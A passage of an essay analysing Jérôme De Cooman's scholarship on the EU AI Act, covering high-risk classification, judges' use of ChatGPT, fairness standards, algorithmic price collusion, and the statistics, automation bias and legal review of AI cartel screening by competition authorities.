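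The test would avoid the Humpty Dumpty fallacy, because no system would escape scrutiny just because it was unlisted. Its weakness is that providers would assess their own systems and have an obvious interest in a low score. Cabral's presumption addresses this for listed systems. For unlisted systems, which are De Cooman's concern, Cabral relies on cooperation and enforcement, and a regulator would have to find the doubtful self-assessments among a very large number of systems.

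Letting the Commission designate individual AI systems as high-risk, even if Annex III does not cover them, would be a smaller change and might achieve most of the same benefit. The Commission already has a similar power over general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Extending this power to individual systems would keep the certainty of a list for most companies and let the Commission act on a dangerous system without waiting for a new law.

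Guidelines cannot fill the gap, because they can only explain what is already on the high-risk list. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. They were due by 2 February, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The draft interprets the terms of Article 6 and gives practical examples, which should make classification easier. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

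### Judges who use ChatGPT

The list is also hard to apply to systems that have no fixed use. In *Commentaire du Règlement UE sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a talk in Liège, De Cooman (2025) discussed judges who had used ChatGPT in their work. One Colombian case concerned a child's fundamental rights in a medical matter, and another concerned how to hold a hearing in the metaverse. A Dutch judge used it to help estimate what a homeowner had lost when a neighbour's building work shaded his solar panels.

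Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" by a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The judges used ChatGPT for roughly these purposes. But under the Act the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and in its European terms of April 2025 OpenAI told users not to rely on output about a person for legal decisions affecting that person. On this reading, ChatGPT is not high-risk even when a judge uses it in court.

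The Act might close this gap by giving a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. But if asking ChatGPT a legal question counts as changing its purpose, the judge would have to produce technical documentation for a model that only OpenAI can inspect, a result the legislators can't have wanted.

The exemptions don't settle whether a judge's use of ChatGPT is high-risk either. De Cooman asks whether such use might count as improving finished work or as a narrow procedural task. Polishing the style of a completed judgment probably would. He quotes the English judge Lord Birss, who had ChatGPT produce a summary that he was about to write himself and whose content he already knew. That use is harder to classify because the work was not finished, although Lord Birss could recognise a wrong answer. The Dutch judge's use is the clearest case against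 an exemption, because an estimate that feeds into the damages can change the outcome. The same product could therefore be exempt or high-risk depending on how the judge uses it.

De Cooman adds that, judging by their rulings, none of the judges in the three cases met the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the 2024 Act, because they did not verify ChatGPT's answers or address the risk that it had invented them. This is a valid criticism of their practice, but it does not show that they broke the law, because the duty began in February 2025, after all three rulings, and Colombia is not in the EU.

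### Standards as a means of compliance

Providers of high-risk systems will mainly show that they meet the requirements by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As Bertolini and colleagues explain, these standards are never binding. But a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. Most companies will therefore have a strong reason to follow the standards, which gives the people who write them a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice.

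This is uncomfortable when the subject is fairness. De Cooman discussed the standardisation of fairness under the AI Act in a 2025 talk in Paris, *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. A perfectly accurate hiring tool selects 60 men and 30 women, so men are twice as likely to be selected. A tool that selects 45 of each gives both groups the same chance of selection, but it has to reject 15 qualified men and accept 15 unqualified women.

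Both tools are fair by one reasonable definition and unfair by another. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not specify which definition to use. If a standard specifies one, a technical committee will have made a political decision about who gets a job. If the standard only requires providers to document the definition they used, providers make that decision. Applicants have no say in either case.

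## AI in cartels and in competition enforcement

Companies can use AI to collude, and competition authorities can use it to catch them. In *Outsmarting Pac-Man with Artificial Intelligence*, De Cooman (2023) explains this contest with an analogy from the economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel. Pac-Man is an international cartel, the dots he eats are consumers' money, and the ghosts that chase him are competition authorities. Each ghost follows a fixed routine, so a good player learns to predict and avoid it. AI might let the authorities abandon their fixed routines, but it might also help the cartel evade them.

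### Collusion without an agreement

Competitors can keep prices high without agreeing to. Two petrol stations on the same road may each notice that the other matches every price cut within the hour, so both stop cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion. In tacit algorithmic collusion, which De Cooman usually calls "autonomous", pricing software learns to keep prices high in the same way, without anyone telling it to collude.

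EU law is hard to apply to collusion between pricing programs that never communicate. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between competitors. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that a company must set its own policy but may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do. In *Woodpulp* (1993), it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Two programs that track each other's public prices without exchanging messages seem to stay within these limits. *A tale of obsession* (De Cooman, 2025) reports a consensus that such collusion would escape enforcement, because an infringement requires a meeting of minds.

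Other uses of pricing software are easier to prosecute. In *Droit de la concurrence et pratiques (anti)concurrentielles algorithmiques*, slides for a course in Brussels, De Cooman (2024) gives the example of online poster sellers who agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement, which is an ordinary cartel. Competitors may also hand their pricing to the same outside provider, knowing what the effect will be. His example is RealPage, whose software American property owners used.

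The slides' evidence for autonomous collusion comes from simulations of Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the expected profit from each price in each situation, tries out prices and updates the table. In several experiments, such programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war.

De Cooman concludes that autonomous collusion is possible in theory but unlikely in practice. The simulated markets are very simple, and the program's table grows quickly with the number of companies. His figures match a program that chooses among 15 prices and remembers every company's last price. Its table needs 15<sup>*n*+1</sup> cells for *n* companies, which is 3,375 for two companies, about 50,000 for three and more than 750,000 for four. Learning is also slow. He equates the 500,000 rounds that one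 experiment needed with 43 months.

These objections are weaker than they look. The figure of forty-three months is based on a price change roughly every four minutes. At one change per second, 500,000 rounds take six days, although few shops sell enough in a second to learn anything from it. The problem of table size applies only to programs that use a table. De Cooman acknowledges that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, is much faster, but objects that it needs a lot of tuning. A pricing agent built on a language model doesn't start from an empty table either.

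A senior Commission official said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. Some or all of them may concern the easier kinds of case.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, proposed in 2017 that companies build pricing software that cannot collude. De Cooman asks what the programmer should forbid. The programs in the experiments did not communicate, so a ban on communication would change nothing. A ban on considering rivals' prices would remove the freedom that *Suiker Unie* protects. Testing the software before release would require a simulated market, and a crude simulation would reject harmless software.

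De Cooman is more hopeful about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out pricing software under an authority's supervision. The authority would learn how the software behaves, but someone would still have to decide whether parallel pricing that is lawful for people should be unlawful for software.

In a 2021 talk, *The EU's AI proposal*, De Cooman asked whether the Proposal might address algorithmic collusion "through the back door". The final Act hardly does, since Annex III lists pricing software only for life and health insurance. However, supervisory authorities must tell competition authorities each year about anything relevant they find.

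### How cartel screening works

Most of De Cooman's published work on competition concerns detection. Authorities now depend heavily on leniency, under which a cartel member confesses in return for immunity or a lower fine. More than 90% of the Commission's investigations start that way, according to figures he cites. The European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that the Commission was opening fewer cases on its own initiative, because it had less capacity to monitor markets and its cases had become more complex.

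De Cooman puts the probability of detecting a cartel at about 15%. One of his sources, a 1991 study by the economists Peter Bryant and E. Woodrow Eckard, gives 13 to 17%, but that is an upper estimate for a single year. At 15% a year, a cartel would have about a 62% chance of being caught over six years. The study also used only cartels that authorities had caught, so it provides little evidence about those that are never found.

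Fines deter cartels more when detection is more likely. In an example from De Cooman's slides, a cartel gains 10 and has a 10% chance of getting caught, so only a fine above 100 deters a company that weighs the risk against the profit. Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed. A higher chance of detection also gives cartel members more reason to confess first, so screening could make leniency work better.

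Screening works in three stages:

1. **Triage:** the authority searches market data for signs of collusion. Structural screens look for conditions that make it easy, such as few sellers, high barriers to entry and near-identical products. Behavioural screens look for its traces, such as prices that barely vary or market shares that never move.
2. **Verification:** officials investigate the flagged companies and try to rule out innocent explanations. They may carry out a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of a company's premises.
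3. **Prosecution:** the authority brings a case if the investigation confirms the suspicion.

AI belongs to the first stage. Developers train a model on past episodes labelled as collusion or competition. Ideally the episodes come from the market under examination, but they may come from a similar one, such as the market for the same product in another region. De Cooman reports that traditional statistical screens are reliable at most 50% of the time, and AI screens more than 80% of the time.

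### False alarms and missed cartels

Even an accurate cartel screen can be wrong about most of the markets it flags, because cartels are rare. De Cooman makes this point without numbers, so the figures here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and the screen catches 90% of the cartels and wrongly flags 10% of the other markets. It would flag 116 markets, 98 of them wrongly.

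| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No cartel | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The screen classifies 900 of the 1,000 markets correctly, but only 18 of its 116 flags (about 16%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2%. An accuracy figure above 80% is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag, especially if researchers measured it on data in which cartels were common.

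The flags are still useful, since a flagged market is nearly eight times as likely as an average one to contain a cartel. De Cooman compares screening to an ultrasound of the thyroid, which finds a lump but cannot show whether it is cancerous. The ultrasound is useful even though a biopsy has to follow. The comparison works better if officials first make simple checks, such as looking for a change in costs that explains the prices, than if they go straight from the flag to a dawn raid.

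Some false alarms arise because tacit collusion is lawful. De Cooman points out in *Nomos et Paideia* that a screen cannot distinguish it from unlawful collusion, because both can produce the same prices. If pricing software learns to collude by itself, screens will flag more markets in which prices are too high but nobody has broken the law. The UK competition authority is already screening for algorithm-driven coordination, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Heightened antitrust scrutiny of algorithms and AI*.

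Missed cartels are harder to study because the training data contain only cartels that authorities discovered, mostly through a member's confession. These may differ from cartels whose members stay loyal. The examples labelled "competition" may also include undiscovered cartels, which would train the model to classify successful collusion as competition. Many cartels form when prices fall, but the animal feed phosphates cartel did not, so a screen based only on falling prices would have missed it.

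Training data can be too scarce as well as unrepresentative. The UK authority trained a tool for finding rigged bids on about 100 tenders with 500 bids, which De Cooman considers far too few. Each public buyer also ran a separate copy, so no copy learned from the others' data. Companies have better data on their own prices, but an authority that asks for it may alert the cartel.

In his slides, De Cooman describes a way to build a larger training set from a small set of carefully checked cases. Developers train a model on the checked cases, use it to label a batch of unchecked ones, add that batch to the training data and repeat. This saves labour, but if the best-hidden cartels are unlike any that have been discovered, the model will probably label them as competition and then train on those wrong labels.

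Feedback from enforcement can make the problem worse. If officials investigate only flagged markets, they find new cartels only there, and those cases become the next training data. Some markets could end up free of scrutiny. De Cooman suggests giving less weight to cases that the system itself selected. Investigating a few unflagged markets at random would also help, because it could reveal kinds of cartel that the screen misses.

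### Automation bias and the duty to give reasons

De Cooman expects officials to follow the screen too readily. An official can cite the screen's output when agreeing with it but has to explain any disagreement. Officials may also fear overruling a system that is "statistically more often right than wrong".

How much that last reason matters depends on whether the screen flags a market. In the invented example, the screen is right about most markets but wrong about most of those it flags. Officials who keep finding nothing might start to ignore it, a risk De Cooman also mentions. Excessive trust may be more dangerous when the screen does not flag a market, because nobody investigates and any mistake goes unnoticed.

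Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, and the Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it orders a dawn raid. In *Nexans* and *Prysmian* (2012), the General Court accepted that an inspection decision covering all electric cables was clear enough, but found that the Commission lacked grounds to suspect the whole sector. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request for information because its reasons were "excessively succinct, vague and generic". De Cooman infers that "the AI system said so" would not justify a raid. If a court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission cannot use the evidence it collected in the raid.

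De Cooman's argument is convincing for opaque models, where officials cannot tell which factors produced the flag or how much each one counted. But many screens are simple. An official can explain that bids in one region differ by 1% while bids for similar work elsewhere differ by 10%, and a court can examine that reason whether or not a computer found the pattern. He accepts that officials can meet the duty if they disclose how the system weighed the factors and how far its recommendation determined their decision.

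### Whether the AI Act covers competition authorities

De Cooman looked to the Proposal for solutions, although he thought it did not apply to EU competition proceedings. He thought this because the explanatory memorandum said the Proposal was "without prejudice" to EU competition law, and because he had concluded in the Humpty Dumpty article that these proceedings fell outside the Proposal's material scope.

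The first reason is weak because "without prejudice" normally means that a new law leaves an older one intact. The AI Act also leaves data protection law intact, yet a hiring tool that processes personal data is still on the high-risk list. The second reason is better because the law-enforcement area of Annex III covers authorities that deal with criminal offences, and Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's cartel procedure, states that its fines are not criminal.

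The final Act leads to the same result for most screens. It keeps the link to criminal offences, and most of the law-enforcement uses it lists concern individuals, such as predicting whether a person will offend, whereas cartel screens examine markets and companies. The result is less certain in countries such as Ireland that prosecute cartels as crimes, because Annex III includes software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The European Court of Human Rights has also treated competition fines as criminal when applying the right to a fair trial. The Act does not define "criminal offence", so De Cooman's 2026 paper on that term matters for competition authorities.

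If the high-risk requirements did apply, they would help with several of these problems:

- **Article 13 (transparency):** officials would have to be able to interpret the output. De Cooman takes this to include the probability that a flag is correct, which is useful only if the calculation reflects how rare cartels are.
- **Article 14 (human oversight):** its rules on automation bias and on overruling a system would protect against blind trust in a flag.
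- **Article 15 (accuracy):** developers would have to achieve appropriate accuracy and deal with feedback loops. De Cooman added accuracy to his list of useful requirements in the abstract of a 2023 webinar, *AI detection of anticompetitive behaviours*.

He also wanted to borrow the data rules in Article 10, but called its requirement for "complete" and error-free data unrealistic. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

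In 2023, De Cooman recommended that the developers and users of cartel screens follow these requirements voluntarily, although he thinks voluntary codes for unlisted systems seldom change what developers do. Competition authorities have a stronger incentive to comply, because an authority that cannot explain its screen may lose in court. But companies can challenge the use of a screen only if they know about it, and an authority could use a screen's flag to choose its target, gather other evidence and cite only that evidence in its decision.

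### A second pair of eyes

De Cooman doubts that telling officials about automation bias is enough to prevent it. His main remedy is a four-eyes principle, under which a second official must approve both the decision and its reasoning before it takes effect. He proposed it in 2023 and developed it in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?* (2024). The AI Act already has a similar rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

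De Cooman's models are the Belgian and French competition authorities. In Belgium, the *Auditorat* investigates and drafts a decision, and a separate college decides whether to impose a fine. The French authority has a similar division. The Commission does both jobs itself, and De Cooman considers it unrealistic to expect it to separate them. He would instead extend the role of its Hearing Officer, an independent official who protects companies' procedural rights. The Hearing Officer would check whether staff had the training to recognise automation bias, and could require investigators to explain how they had considered other information and other possible outcomes.

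The analogy with the Belgian authority is imperfect. Splitting investigation from decision works against commitment bias, the reluctance to abandon a case after months of work, because the person deciding has not done that work. But automation bias comes from trust in the machine, which a newcomer may share. One of the studies De Cooman cites, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better than Individuals?* (2000) by Linda Skitka and colleagues, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. Training about the bias reduced this error. The crews worked together, so the result does not rule out a benefit from independent review, but it supports the training more than it supports requiring a second signature.

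A reviewer would be more independent if they assessed the market data before seeing the screen's result. Even then, reviewing only flagged markets would not find the cartels that the screen missed.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the Belgian college normally receives a case after the investigation, when any raid has already happened. If it had to approve the use of the screen before the raid, it would later judge a case it had helped start, which would bring back some of the commitment bias that the split is meant to prevent. The Hearing Officer would face a similar conflict if a company complained about a raid the officer had approved.

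De Cooman acknowledges that the review would lengthen proceedings, but thinks the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents a raid from being annulled. That is plausible if reviewers look only at proposed raids. Reviewing all 116 flags in the example would take far more staff time, much of it spent on markets that investigators would have dropped anyway.

In the 2024 article, De Cooman describes the Hearing Officer as the overseer "required by" Article 14, which assumes that Article 14 applies to the Commission's screens. It probably does not, so his proposal has to rest on the duty to give reasons and on fair procedure, which are good enough grounds for it.

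### Regulation by design

Screens that steer officials and pricing software with built-in compliance are both examples of what De Cooman calls regulation by design. De Cooman (2021), in *From the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence by Society*, defines it as "any alteration of human or technological behaviour through algorithmic code or data". He is concerned about a reversal in which AI regulates society instead of society regulating AI. The paper won the prize for best junior paper at a conference in Namur, according to ULiège's *Jérôme De Cooman reçoit le 'Best Junior Paper Award'*.

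The definition of regulation is very broad. It covers both a program that blocks a forbidden price and a screen that recommends an investigation, even though an official can reject the recommendation. It also does not require anyone to intend the change in behaviour, so a biased dataset could count as regulation.

De Cooman argues that if code is the new regulation, coders are the new regulators. He proposes one procedural and one substantive safeguard to make regulation by design more compatible with fundamental rights. The university provides the full paper only on request, and the public abstract does not describe either safeguard.

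His claim about coders fits cartel screening fairly well. Suppose a programmer makes the screen in the earlier example stricter, so that it catches 14 of the 20 cartels and wrongly flags 2% of the other markets. It now produces about 34 flags instead of 116, missing four more cartels but wrongly flagging 78 fewer markets. Competition law does not specify which version is better. The head of the authority can choose between them, but if nobody asks where the threshold is, the programmer makes the choice.
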